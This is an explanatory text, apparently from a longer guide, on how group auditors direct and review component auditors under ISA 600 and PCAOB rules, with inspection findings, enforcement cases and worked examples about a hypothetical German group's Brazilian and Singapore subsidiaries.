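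A group like the German one in the example would want to know whether inspections improve a firm's work for clients that are not listed in the United States, since inspectors never look at those audits. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied such clients in 55 countries and found that their audits improved after a firm's first inspection, more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. A plausible explanation is that firms change their training and methods for all their audits, so an inspection prompted by one client listed in New York also improves the Brazilian subsidiary's audit.

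Shroff (2019), in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*, measured the financial consequences of these inspections using a *difference-in-differences* design. This design compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally. According to an earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, the first group was non-US companies that were not subject to American regulation themselves but whose auditors the PCAOB had inspected. The second was matched companies that the inspections did not affect.

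After an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside finance worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company the size of the example group's Singapore subsidiary, with perhaps 600 million euros of assets, this would mean about 8 million euros of finance and 3 million of investment. The effects were larger for companies short of money and in countries where no regulator inspected auditors. The effect on finance was also larger in countries with low corruption and a strong rule of law, so a good inspection report seems to help most where lenders can enforce their contracts.

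Shroff's results concern how far lenders and investors trusted the accounts, and that trust could rise without the accounts getting better. The same limit applies to Chen and Conaway's share-price study, which comes closest to the question of component auditors. It covers American multinationals with large operations in countries that refused inspections. About 80% of the audits of Fortune 500 companies involve auditors from more than one country, according to a 2016 PCAOB analysis that the study cites, and foreign auditors can account for half the hours.

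Chen and Conaway found that share prices fell by an average of 0.43% around news that a country had denied the PCAOB access, and rose by 0.72% when it later gained access. The average company, worth roughly 10 billion dollars, lost 45 million dollars and later gained 75 million. The study covers events from 2010 to 2018, but American audit firms had to disclose which other firms they used only from 2017. For one of their two samples, Chen and Conaway therefore used companies' lists of subsidiaries to infer which audits probably involved foreign firms. Investors might also have been reacting to what the news about access implied for a country's relations with the United States, although the researchers also found reactions to individual firms' inspection reports.

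Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that firms do better work when an outsider may check it. They are little help to a group auditor comparing two firms that are both open to inspection.

### Why the Big Four's rates fell

How useful inspection results are to a group auditor depends on whether inspectors are equally strict from year to year. That consistency came into doubt in August 2026, when the PCAOB published its reports on the six largest American firms. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. According to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026), the rate was 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC, 13% at KPMG, and about a third at BDO and Grant Thornton.

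*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argued that the PCAOB might have become more lenient. It calculated that a fall in the deficiency rate as large as the Big Four's, from 20% to 8%, would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each firm, so the fall means about 20 deficient audits across the four firms instead of about 51. The calculation effectively rules out luck if inspectors chose audits the same way in both years. But if they chose less risky audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in the firms' work or the inspectors' strictness.

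The blog's evidence for its suspicion is circumstantial. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year. The blog also noted that all four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 those on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one, and the blog thought it plausible that one of these challenges had removed findings. It considered a challenge before the board more likely, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC reviews a challenge, and none had appeared.

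The dates are weak evidence that the late reports lost findings. EY's report was late and had a 5% rate, but Deloitte had the same rate and its report was one of the first two. The blog says the board might have found Deloitte's objections easier to deal with, but admits that any answer is speculative because the law keeps the process confidential.

There is also some evidence of real improvement. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in September 2025 that preliminary results showed fewer deficiencies than in 2024, as Ho (2025) reported in *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Botic credited the firms' efforts over several years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025). The new board cannot have caused the whole fall, because Logothetis did not take over until February 2026,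 but Botic gave no figure and most of the fall could have come later. PCAOB staff suggested that the smaller improvement in 2024 may have come from more face-to-face work, better training, more resources and better supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). EY attributed its own result to a "transformation" of its audit practice, which Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* quoted with some amusement.

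The staff update of October 2026 helps a little in choosing between the explanations. The rate for the other American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year fell from 52% to 18%, a larger drop than the Big Four's, which should not have happened if the PCAOB had become more lenient towards the Big Four alone. The rate for non-US network firms rose slightly, but it should have fallen if the PCAOB had become more lenient everywhere. Two explanations still fit most of the figures. Either American firms improved, or inspectors became more lenient towards American firms in general. Neither fully explains the fall from 76% to 58% among non-US firms outside the networks.

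IFIAR's members found problems in 35% of the audits by the six largest networks that they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). This agrees with the PCAOB's results for non-US network firms, but it does not show whether the American members of those networks improved.

Enforcement did weaken. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before Williams left in July and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). This makes the blog's suspicion somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because enforcement is separate from inspection and cases naturally slow down when a chair leaves.

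The most direct test would be to compare the inspectors' original findings with the published reports. For 2024 they seem to have been close. The staff first estimated the overall rate at 39%, and the later figure is 38%. PCAOB (2025) described the first estimate as based on the comments inspectors send to firms. Nobody outside the PCAOB and the SEC can make this comparison for 2025, but each firm knows what its own draft report contained. The blog suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the drafts and for any letters challenging the findings. The PCAOB allows firms to share both with them.

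Some of the fall is probably real, since it began before the new board arrived and continued an earlier trend. It is unclear how much, and Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working to identify the causes. Until it does, a group auditor would be unwise to supervise an American component auditor less closely because its rate fell in 2025. Logothetis also plans to overhaul the inspection programme, which may make comparisons harder (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

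## Directing the other auditor and rechecking its work

Once the group auditor has decided that the Brazilian firm is good enough to use, it has to tell the firm what to do and later decide how much of the firm's work to check. The IAASB treats this as two-way communication throughout the audit and leaves the amount of checking to the group auditor. Depending mainly on the risks, the group auditor might read much of the Brazilian file or only a short summary of it.

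### What the group auditor sends

The group auditor has to tell the component auditor who is responsible for what and when it expects to hear back. It has to pass on the related parties it is aware of, any doubts about whether the group can stay in business, and anything it knows that bears on the risks at the subsidiary. It also sends the subsidiary's performance materiality and the threshold for reporting errors.

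The instructions to the Brazilian firm might include this passage:

> Please audit the subsidiary's figures for the year to 31 December 2026, working to a limit of 2.9 million euros. Report every error above 100,000 euros, including errors that local managers have corrected. We see a significant risk that managers will record January sales in December, because their bonuses depend on the year's sales. Send us your planned tests of revenue by 30 October. One customer belongs to the brother of the group's sales director. Tell us if you find any other customer with a connection of this kind. We will visit you in the week of 18 January.

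A team that received only the limit and the deadline would have less reason to concentrate on the last days of December.

The IAASB does not require written instructions, and it notes that a meeting may suit an urgent matter better than emails. Written instructions matter more when the other firm is outside the network. Firms rate risks by different methods, so the Singapore firm may mean something different by "high risk" than the German one, and the group auditor may have to explain which method it wants.

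Component auditors should also report back early on the risks and related parties they know of, and on any threat to the group's survival. The Brazilian manager might know, for example, that the subsidiary's largest distributor can return unsold goods until March, so part of December's revenue may never materialise even if all the goods were shipped on time. The IAASB also wants component auditors to feel able to discuss the work they are assigned.

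### Who designs the tests

The group auditor can choose the tests or let the component auditor choose them. If the component auditor chooses the tests for a higher-risk area, paragraph 42 of ISA 600 requires the group auditor to evaluate the design of those tests and how the component auditor carried them out.

Design can matter more than the number of items. Suppose the Brazilian managers record 4 million euros of January sales in the last week of December. The books then show 16 million euros of sales for that week and 600 million for the year, and for simplicity all invoices are the same size. The Brazilian team proposes to test 120 invoices, chosen at random from the whole year. The chance that the sample contains none of the misdated invoices is:

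(1 − 4/600)^120 = about 45%

If the team instead tests 40 invoices from the last week, the chance is:

(1 − 4/16)^40 = about 0.001%

The second plan takes a third of the work and almost never misses the problem. A group auditor who reads the plan in October can ask for the change, but one who first looks at the file in February may find 120 properly tested invoices with no errors.

### What the component auditor reports

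When the component auditor finishes, the group auditor must ask it to report on the eleven matters that paragraph 45 lists. The answers below are invented.

| Matter | What the Brazilian firm might report |
|---|---|
| The figures it worked on | The subsidiary's accounts for 2026, with revenue of 600 million euros |
| Whether it did the work requested | Yes, except that it attended one stock count on 4 January instead of 31 December |
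| Whether it complied with the ethical rules | Yes |
| Breaches of laws or regulations | A late sales-tax return |
| Errors above the threshold, corrected or not | 1.2 million euros of January sales recorded in December, since corrected |
| Signs of bias among managers | Estimates of bad debts that are always at the optimistic end |
| Weaknesses in controls | One employee can both add a customer and approve its credit |
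| Fraud or suspected fraud that caused a material misstatement of the subsidiary's figures | None found |
| Other significant matters it has raised locally | A letter to the subsidiary's directors about old stock |
| Anything else relevant to the group | The finance director would not sign one of the usual written statements |
| Its overall findings or conclusions | The figures are acceptable for the group audit |

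The component auditor should not leave all of this to the final report. It may tell the group auditor at once about a suspected fraud, a new significant risk or a large and unusual transaction, so that there is still time to change the audit plan.

The group auditor has to discuss significant matters with the Brazilian firm, the local managers or head office, as appropriate. It should telephone about the finance director's refusal, which could reflect a dispute over wording or something the director knows to be untrue. It should also consider a long list of errors, even if the managers have corrected them all, since the IAASB points out that finding more errors than expected may mean that more remain undetected.

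The group auditor must also check that the group accounts use the same figures the component auditor reported on. If the Brazilian firm audited revenue of 600 million euros and head office consolidated 604 million, somebody added 4 million after the audit team had finished.

The subsidiary's managers sometimes need information that head office has not given them, such as a plan to close the Brazilian factory. Such a plan may reduce the value of the factory in the subsidiary's own accounts, which the Brazilian firm also audits. The group auditor must ask head office to tell the managers, and must go to the group's board if head office refuses. If that fails, the group auditor has to consider advising the Brazilian firm to hold back its report on the subsidiary, as far as confidentiality rules allow.

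### How much of the file to read

The answers in the table are the Brazilian firm's own account of its work. The group auditor then has to decide whether to read more of the *audit documentation*, the record of procedures, evidence and conclusions. Under paragraph 47, it considers the work the component auditor did, that auditor's competence, and how closely the group auditor has already supervised and reviewed the work.

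The IAASB does not set a percentage of papers to read or tests to repeat. It suggests a more detailed review where there is a significant risk. Other factors are how far the component auditor helped to assess the risks, which difficult judgements it made, and how competent its senior staff are at reviewing their juniors' work. If the group auditor has never worked with the component auditor before, it might give more detailed instructions, talk to it more often or send more experienced people to oversee it. The group engagement partner must personally review the documentation of significant matters and judgements, which often includes component auditors' papers.

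Suppose the Brazilian team tested 120 invoices and made mistakes on six. A group auditor who repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 41% chance of finding at least one mistake. Repeating 30 raises the chance to about 83%. Both figures assume that the group auditor recognises any mistake they come across. If one inexperienced assistant made all six mistakes, the group auditor would do better to ask who tested which invoices and start with the assistant's.

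A fixed minimum would stop a group auditor from reading almost nothing, and an inspector could verify it easily. But a group auditor could meet a 10% minimum by rereading the payroll tests and skipping revenue. The standard relies instead on the group auditor's written record of its supervision and review, which may include the reasons for choosing particular papers and visits. Inspectors can challenge those reasons, but without a fixed minimum it is harder to prove that a review was inadequate.

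If local law forbids the component auditor to send its file abroad, the group auditor may be able to read it at the component auditor's office, meet the component auditor elsewhere or view the papers remotely. Otherwise, the group auditor might have to rely on a memorandum and a conversation, which are much weaker because the component auditor decides what goes into them. The IAASB leaves it to professional judgement whether these are enough.

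### What the American rules add

The PCAOB's current rules, which apply to fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024, set more fixed steps for the same exchange. Under *AS 1201*, the lead auditor must tell the other auditor in writing what work to do, which risks it has identified at the location, and the limits for errors. The other auditor sends back a written description of the tests it plans, and the lead auditor reviews it and puts any changes in writing.

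The lead auditor decides how detailed the other auditor's description of its planned tests must be, based on how much supervision the work needs. If the work needs more supervision, the lead auditor may have to choose the tests itself. When the work is done, the other auditor must affirm in writing whether it followed the instructions. If it departed from them, it must explain why and describe what it did instead. The lead auditor then determines from all this whether the other auditor did the work as instructed and whether either of them needs to get more evidence.

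The lead auditor also cannot rely on a summary alone. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* lists documents that the signing office must obtain, review and keep before the company can use its report:

- a document that identifies all significant findings, with the supporting papers it refers to
- the significant risks, the auditor's response to each and the results
- information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusions on significant matters
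- findings that affect the consolidation, and enough information to match the audited figures to the group accounts
- a schedule of errors, with their causes and an evaluation of those left uncorrected
- serious weaknesses in internal controls
- signed letters from management, and everything the audit committee needs to hear

Most of these would help the partner in Germany question the Brazilian firm. The contradictory information is probably the most valuable, because people tend to leave it out of summaries. But the requirement works only if the other auditor noticed the contradiction and recorded it honestly. The SEC notice describes a 2018 disciplinary case in which other auditors misrepresented their work to the lead auditor.

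### The rule that AS 1201 replaced

The document list is much older than the 2024 rules. The PCAOB first required it for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004, and *AS 1205* still contained it when the board withdrew that standard. The 2024 rules changed the supervision around the documents.

Under AS 1205, the older standard, a lead auditor could take responsibility for another firm's work after making inquiries and coordinating with that firm. The lead auditor had to collect certain documents, but only had to consider visiting the other firm, reviewing its planned tests, or reading more of its file. Beyond the required documents, the lead auditor alone decided how much to check.

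| Step | AS 1205 | AS 1201 | ISA 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Appropriate in some cases | Required in writing | Required, but not necessarily in writing |
| Review of planned tests | Something to consider | Required, in as much detail as the risks call for | Required in higher-risk areas |
| Statement that the work followed instructions | No written statement required | Required in writing, with reasons for any departure | Group auditor must ask whether the component auditor did the work |
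| Fixed list of documents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reading more of the file | Something to consider | Depends on the supervision needed | Group auditor decides whether it is necessary |

Under AS 1205, a lead auditor could have collected the documents for the Brazilian subsidiary in February, considered a visit and decided against it. It could have learned only then that the team had spread its invoice tests evenly over the year.

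AS 1205 also did not explicitly require the lead auditor to look more closely where the risk was greater, which the SEC notice gives as one reason for replacing the standard. Another was that inspectors had found faults in other auditors' work that lead auditors had missed, in some cases after doing everything AS 1205 described.

Some large firms had already gone further than the old rule, with frequent calls and reviews of other auditors' working papers in the riskiest areas. The new rules should therefore matter most to firms that had not, and they will also cost more to follow. In an alert to auditors, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2024) expected more work for both lead auditors and other auditors, particularly where they belong to different networks. Some commenters on the PCAOB's proposals wanted more room for the lead auditor's judgement, while others wanted more direction. The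 PCAOB planned to study the effects and report no earlier than 2026.

Seeing the planned tests before anyone carries them out seems likely to bring some benefit, since a poor plan is much easier to fix in October than in February. The written affirmation probably adds less because, like a firm's statement about its own competence, it is weak evidence.

### When one component auditor supervises another

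If the Brazilian firm supervises an auditor in Argentina, the PCAOB calls the arrangement a *multi-tiered audit*. The Brazilian firm helps check the Argentine firm's competence and independence, and may also send it instructions, review its planned tests and collect its documents.

The lead auditor then has to evaluate how well the Brazilian firm supervised the Argentine one. If the Brazilian firm sent the instructions, the lead auditor must also obtain and keep documentation of the work requested. But the Brazilian firm may hold the Argentine documents and include their information in its own documentation. The PCAOB lets the lead auditor consider the Brazilian review when deciding how much of the Argentine work, "if any", to review itself, so the partner in Germany could sign without reading any Argentine working papers.

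This arrangement is weak because each summary leaves something out. Suppose the Argentine team misses 20% of material errors and the Brazilian reviewer catches half of those, so 10% remain. The German partner reads only the Brazilian summary, which contains some trace of perhaps one in five of the remaining errors, and spots half of those. The partner therefore catches a tenth of the remaining errors, and 9% of all material errors get through. If the partner instead read the Argentine papers on the riskiest areas and caught half the remaining errors, only 5% would get through. These figures are invented, and they understate the errors missed under both arrangements, because three reviewers who read the same misleading document will probably all accept it.

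When the partner judges whether the lead auditor does enough of the audit to sign for the group, the PCAOB lets the partner count supervision of the Brazilian firm and of any other firm the lead auditor supervises directly, but not the Brazilian firm's supervision of the Argentine firm.

The IAASB's international standard covers such chains more briefly. It allows the partner to assign tasks to team members, who may assign them further, while the partner keeps overall responsibility for quality.

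### A review plan for the example group

The German group auditor might plan three very different levels of review for work in Brazil and Singapore:

| Area | Why this level | What the group auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian payroll | Routine, with few judgements | Reads a summary of the work in February |
| Brazilian revenue | Managers have a reason to record sales early | Reviews the planned tests in October, visits in January and reads the file |
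| Singapore cash | 600 million euros, and a component auditor outside the network | Writes to the banks itself in January |

Suppose the Brazilian subsidiary has 2,000 employees with average pay of 30,000 euros, so its payroll should be about 60 million euros. The group auditor asks the Brazilian audit firm to compare the recorded figure with this estimate and to check the contracts of 25 employees. The firm replies with a two-page memorandum.

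The IAASB accepts that a summary may be enough on its own where the group auditor specified the procedures. It does not say this about one part of a full audit, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a routine balance like this one. Under the American rules, the lead auditor would still need the listed documents from the Brazilian firm, so it could rely on a memorandum alone only for the payroll.

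The group auditor can tell from the memorandum whether the firm answered the request and whether the figure matches the one in the consolidation. It can also compare the number of employees with head office's records. But it cannot tell whether anyone opened the 25 contracts. If a local manager has added invented employees to both the payroll and the staff list, the estimate will agree with the false figure. The group auditor accepts that risk because a payroll fraud would have to inflate the figure by a sixth to reach the group's materiality of 10 million euros.

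In October, the group auditor agrees that the Brazilian team will test revenue by checking 40 invoices from the last week of December. The group auditor then has to find out whether the team did so properly. Its reviewer may need to read Portuguese or have the important papers translated.

A reader of the file can see which invoices the team chose, who tested them, and who reviewed the work and when. The reader may notice that the team tested only 25 invoices, that nobody followed up on a delivery note dated January, or that the manager approved three weeks of work in one evening.

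However, the file may not contain the invoices. The PCAOB requires auditors to identify the items they inspected, but requires abstracts or copies only for significant contracts and agreements. For an ordinary invoice, the reviewer may see only a number, an amount and a tick. The tick means that somebody claims to have seen a delivery note dated in December. The reviewer cannot tell from it whether the note was genuine, and could not be sure even with a copy.

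A visit in January can settle some of these questions. The group auditor can pick ten of the 40 invoices on arrival, ask for the original delivery notes and compare them with the haulage company's records. It can also ask the assistant who did the tests to explain them, and attend the closing meeting between the Brazilian firm and the local managers. If the warehouse supervisor mentions that the site closed on 23 December, but the file lists deliveries every day until the 31st, the visitor has found a discrepancy that the file alone would not have revealed.

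Local managers know when the visitors are coming and have time to prepare, and a few days is too short to retest a year of sales. The IAASB's advice to be somewhat unpredictable also covers the group auditor's involvement, so the visitors should probably not announce which invoices they want. If they find that the team's work is inadequate, the group auditor must decide what further tests to do and who should do them. The Brazilian team could redo the work if it had misunderstood the dates, but if it ticked notes it had never seen, the group auditor would be wise to send its own staff.

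Even a thorough review of the Singapore firm's file might add almost no assurance about cash, because a forged bank letter that satisfied the local firm would probably satisfy the group auditor too.

The group auditor therefore obtains the *external confirmation* itself, meaning evidence that comes directly from a third party. It finds each bank's address from a source other than the Singapore company, has the company authorise the bank to answer, and asks the bank to reply directly to Germany. The request covers the balance on 31 December and whether the company has pledged any of the money. The group auditor then compares the answers with the Singapore ledger and with the group accounts.

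Anyone reporting a false balance would now have to deceive a group auditor who does not depend on the treasurer or the local firm for the evidence. The confirmation would still fail if a bank employee were part of the fraud, or if the group auditor took the bank's address from a forged letterhead. It also covers only the questions in the request, at a single date.

The Singapore firm therefore still has to examine who can move the money in the same balance, and the payments in the weeks around the year end. If 200 million euros arrived on 30 December from an unfamiliar company and went back on 4 January, the bank's letter would be accurate, but the firm could notice the problem in the January statements.

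## What inspections and studies find about group audits

Audits like the example group's are common among large listed companies. Since mid-2017, a firm that signs the opinion on a company listed in the United States has had to disclose how much other audit firms contributed in a public filing called *Form AP*.

### How often other firms take part

The lead auditor must name each firm that worked at least 5% of the total audit hours and give its share, either exactly or as a range, according to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025). For smaller contributors, it reports only their number and combined share. Firms from the lead auditor's own network count as other firms. Total audit hours exclude the work of some people, including outside specialists, the auditors of equity-method investments and internal auditors who help with the tests.

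Suppose the example group lists its shares in New York and its audit takes 20,000 hours. The German firm works 57% of those hours, the US firm 22%, the Brazilian firm 18% and the Singapore firm 3%. The German firm would name the US and Brazilian firms on Form AP, but would report the Singapore firm only as one unnamed firm with 3%. An investor could not tell that this firm had worked on 60% of the group's cash.

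The PCAOB analysed the forms that firms filed in 2021 and published the results in the 2022 SEC notice.

| Companies | Share of audits in which other firms took part |
|---|---|
| All | 26% |
| Fortune 500 | 68% |
| Large listed companies ("large accelerated filers") | 57% |
| Medium-sized ("accelerated filers") | 36% |
| Small ("non-accelerated filers") | 12% |

The overall share was 30% a year earlier. The PCAOB attributed most of the fall to a rise in special purpose acquisition companies, shell companies that raise money to buy a business and rarely need a second auditor. The Fortune 500 figure is lower than the 80% from the PCAOB's 2016 analysis, which predates Form AP and may have used a different counting method.

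When other firms take part in an audit, there is usually more than one. At least two took part in 61% of these audits, at least five in 28% and at least ten in 11%, and one audit had 63. Other firms worked more than 10% of the hours in 52% of the audits, more than 30% in 19% and more than half in 6%. The example group, where other firms work 43% of the hours, would be unusual but not rare, because the share was above 30% in about a third of the audits led by global network firms outside the United States.

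An older measure gives a much higher share. In the audits involving other auditors that the PCAOB inspected in 2013 and 2014, those auditors covered between a third and a half of the company's assets and revenue on average. One possible reason for the difference is that inspectors chose groups with unusually large foreign operations. Another is that lead auditors spend so many hours on head-office matters that another firm can cover a third of revenue with far less than a third of the hours.

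Lead auditors divided responsibility with another firm in only 36 of the audits reported in 2021, and in 37 to 42 audits in each of the three previous years.

The hours are not always exact, because lead auditors may estimate them when they have no actual figures. PCAOB staff also still find many errors in the forms, especially at auditors of smaller companies, though large firms make them too. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports that PwC's American firm gave inaccurate information about other firms in four of the 61 audits inspectors checked.

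### What inspectors find in other auditors' work

The PCAOB also inspects work that a firm has done for a lead auditor elsewhere. Among the non-US firms in the six largest networks, inspectors found significant deficiencies in 32% of this work in 2011, 38% in 2012 and 42% in 2013. The rate fell in 2014. Across all the firms inspected for such work, the rate stayed at about 30% until 2019, the last year in the SEC notice.

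Some of these auditors had not followed the lead auditor's instructions or had not reported significant accounting problems to the lead auditor. Others had not tested a subsidiary's revenue enough. They had not properly evaluated its policy on when to record a sale, or tested whether sales had taken place or whether the controls over revenue worked.

Inspectors look at finished audits, so most of these deficiencies had presumably got past the lead auditor. The 30% rate does not show how many others the lead auditor caught. Inspectors would see that rate if firms did deficient work in 60% of their assignments and lead auditors found and fixed half of it, or if firms did deficient work in 30% and lead auditors caught none of it. To tell these cases apart, the PCAOB would need to know what the work looked like before the lead auditor reviewed it. Lead auditors' review comments might supply some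 of that information.

### Cases against lead auditors and other auditors

In March 2018 the SEC brought a case against BDO Canada over an audit in which another firm had played a substantial role. As lead auditor, BDO Canada signed the opinion that investors received, but it had not analysed whether it had done enough of the audit itself to take that role. It had not found out whether the other firm was registered with the PCAOB, as the rules required, and it had not instructed that firm to follow PCAOB standards. A partner could have looked up the registration in minutes and given the instruction in one sentence of an email.

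The SEC published a case against another firm, KPMG Inc., on the same day. KPMG Inc.'s analysis of whether it could sign was inadequate, and it had not checked the other auditors' registration either.

In some of the worst cases, lead auditors did little or no auditing and issued a report based on other firms' procedures. PCAOB cases from 2013 involved partners who could not speak, read or write the language of the foreign staff they were supposed to supervise. In a case the PCAOB decided in 2015, the lead auditor did not obtain and keep the results of the other auditor's work on fraud risks.

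The PCAOB has also disciplined the other auditors. The case against the Brazilian partners who audited Sara Lee's subsidiary concerned weak evidence on the money customers owed it. The Mexican partners in the EZCORP case knew about a significant risk at the subsidiary but did not respond to it adequately. They lacked sufficient evidence for their conclusions and then misrepresented their work to the lead auditor.

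This last case is the hardest for a lead auditor to prevent, because the partners who wrote to the lead auditor had done the poor work themselves. Reading the working papers on the known risk would have been more likely to expose it than relying on what the partners wrote, provided the papers had not been falsified.

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often these things happen, since regulators pursue the worst conduct they can prove.

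Independence problems also arise in foreign firms. PwC's American firm told inspectors about 132 possible breaches of the independence rules in a 12-month period, affecting about 4% of its audits of listed clients. Associated firms outside the United States accounted for about a quarter of the possible breaches. These firms provided the services in 18 of the 19 cases where a client's audit committee had not given advance approval, and in all six cases of prohibited services, such as actuarial work. PwC concluded that none of the breaches had impaired its objectivity in the audits it led. The count comes from PwC's own monitoring, so a firm that looked less carefully would report fewer breaches.

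### The regulators' survey

IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) has the widest international figures. The overall deficiency rate was 35% across 836 audits of listed companies by firms in the six largest networks. In 348 of these audits, the regulators looked specifically at how the auditor had handled the group audit.

| Survey year | Audits in which regulators inspected group-audit work | Audits with a group-audit finding | Rate |
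|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 447 | 21 | 5% |
| 2022 | 351 | 25 | 7% |
| 2023 | 356 | 28 | 8% |
| 2024 | 275 | 18 | 7% |
| 2025 | 348 | 18 | 5% |

The fall from 8% to 5% is encouraging but could be due to chance. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 15% of the time.

Some regulators also describe the type of failure. In 2025, 12 of the 15 findings they described were about the group auditor's involvement in the component auditor's work, and the other three were about planning or instructions. In 2021, 14 of 21 were about planning, instructions or materiality. Firms seem to have improved more at the parts of a group audit that they can standardise than at involvement, which depends on a partner's time and judgement.

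None of the 2025 findings concerned the calculation of materiality, but British regulators and professional bodies still complain about how auditors set component limits. Both can be true because an auditor can calculate a limit correctly using a rule of thumb that does not suit the group.

IFIAR's 5% rate and the PCAOB's 30% rate measure different things. IFIAR's covers the group auditor's handling of the group audit, while the PCAOB's covers any serious deficiency in the other auditor's work, such as a poor test of revenue. Regulators in the IFIAR survey also have to put each finding under one heading, so poor testing at a Brazilian subsidiary might appear under "revenue recognition" instead of "group audits". The figures also cover different years and countries. Even so, the gap fits what the PCAOB has found in individual audits, where a lead auditor could comply with the supervision rules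 and still miss bad work.

The survey's results also come late. About 91% of them are for financial years that ended in 2023 or 2024, and the revised ISA 600 first applied to calendar-year audits for 2024. It will take another survey or two to learn whether the new standard has made a difference.

### Do component auditors lower quality, or are groups harder to audit?

There are good reasons to expect other auditors to cause problems. Research on teams in general finds that coordination suffers when people work in different countries, languages and legal systems on tasks that depend on each other. The PCAOB argues that the lead auditor may also supervise too little, because supervision costs it money and investors cannot see how much it does. The other auditor also knows more about its own work than the lead auditor does.

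However, simply comparing audits with and without other firms would be misleading, because large companies use other auditors far more often than small ones and usually have more complicated accounts. Suppose there are 500 large companies and 3,000 small ones, and other firms take part in 68% of the large companies' audits and 12% of the small ones', as in the Form AP data. Suppose also that 10% of large-company audits and 4% of small-company audits fail, whether or not other firms take part. The failure rate would be about 7% for audits with other firms and about 4% for those without, even though the other firms made no difference.

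Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing companies of similar size, but a company usually needs a foreign auditor because it has foreign operations, and those may be hard for any firm to audit. The realistic alternative to a component auditor is often an outsider who does not know the local language or law. A German team that flew to São Paulo to do the Brazilian work itself might do it worse than the local firm.

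Carson and three co-authors (2022), whose conclusions the SEC notice quotes, found that using component auditors was associated with better audits as long as the main auditor did a substantial amount of the work. It was associated with worse audits once the component auditors' involvement passed a certain level.

Local knowledge is a more natural explanation than complexity for the first half of that result. Groups that use component auditors a little are probably more complicated than groups that use none, so complexity alone should make their audits worse. The second half is more ambiguous. A lead auditor who does a small share of the work may understand too little of the group to supervise it, or groups with most of their business abroad may be harder to audit.

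PCAOB inspectors found that the deficiency rate in work other auditors did for lead auditors fell from its 2013 peak around the time some large firms were increasing their supervision. Multinational companies did not become much simpler in a year, so complexity cannot explain the drop. The PCAOB thinks the firms' changes contributed. But rates often fall back after an unusually bad year, and inspectors may have picked different audits.

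In 2019 inspectors also saw better audits where the lead auditor and other auditors communicated regularly. This is weaker evidence that communication improves audits, because careful teams probably communicate more often and also test more thoroughly.

Supervision and complexity probably each explain part of the difference, but there is too little published evidence to estimate how much.

The PCAOB's 2024 rules might allow a better test. Large firms had already adopted many of the new requirements, while smaller American firms' methods generally went no further than the old standard. If audits involving other firms improved more at the smaller firms than at the large ones, and audits not involving other firms showed no such difference, better supervision would be the likely cause. PCAOB staff could make this comparison in their planned study of the rules, which will use data, surveys and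 interviews, according to the PCAOB's *Supervision of Other Auditors* page.

### What inspection results leave out

Much of the evidence above comes from audits that inspectors chose because they looked risky, so the rates may exaggerate how common poor work is. The reports on PwC's American firm allow a rough check. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors chose 139 of its audits for risk and found serious deficiencies in 20, or 14%. They chose another 46 at random or for a special topic and found deficiencies in six, or 13%.

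Choosing risky audits therefore seems to have made little difference at PwC. But the second group had only 46 audits, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 26%. Inspectors concentrate on the harder parts of each audit they choose, so neither figure applies to the average piece of audit work. Two of these three years came before the 2025 results that the CLS Blue Sky Blog questioned.

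For group audits, a bigger gap is that outsiders cannot link the findings to Form AP, because the PCAOB calls the companies "Issuer A" or "Issuer B". It breaks down PwC's results by industry, revenue and auditor tenure, but not by whether other firms took part. Researchers studying whether component auditors make deficiencies more likely have to use other signs of poor quality, such as restatements.

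The published reports on the largest American firms also contain little about component work. Of the 185 PwC audits that inspectors reviewed over the three years, only two had another firm as lead auditor. But in 2025 a special PCAOB team made such audits one of its topics.

Inspectors often cannot tell whether a badly tested figure is correct. They see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books, according to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures. For example, an auditor might have skipped the bank confirmation for a 600 million euro balance that is in fact correct.

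The Center for Audit Quality's count of one restatement in 312 audits also leaves out some errors that inspectors found. In three of PwC's six deficient audits in 2025, inspectors identified an error that PwC had missed. One company classified convertible debt (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) as long-term when the accounting rules did not allow it. The other two made errors in a required disclosure about revenue from existing contracts.

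The company with the convertible debt restated its accounts, but the PCAOB said the restatement was unrelated to its review. Another of the companies corrected its disclosure in a later filing without restating its accounts. Disclosure errors usually matter less to investors than invented profits, so these cases do not prove that deficient audits hide serious misstatements.

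## Using the work of a company's internal auditors

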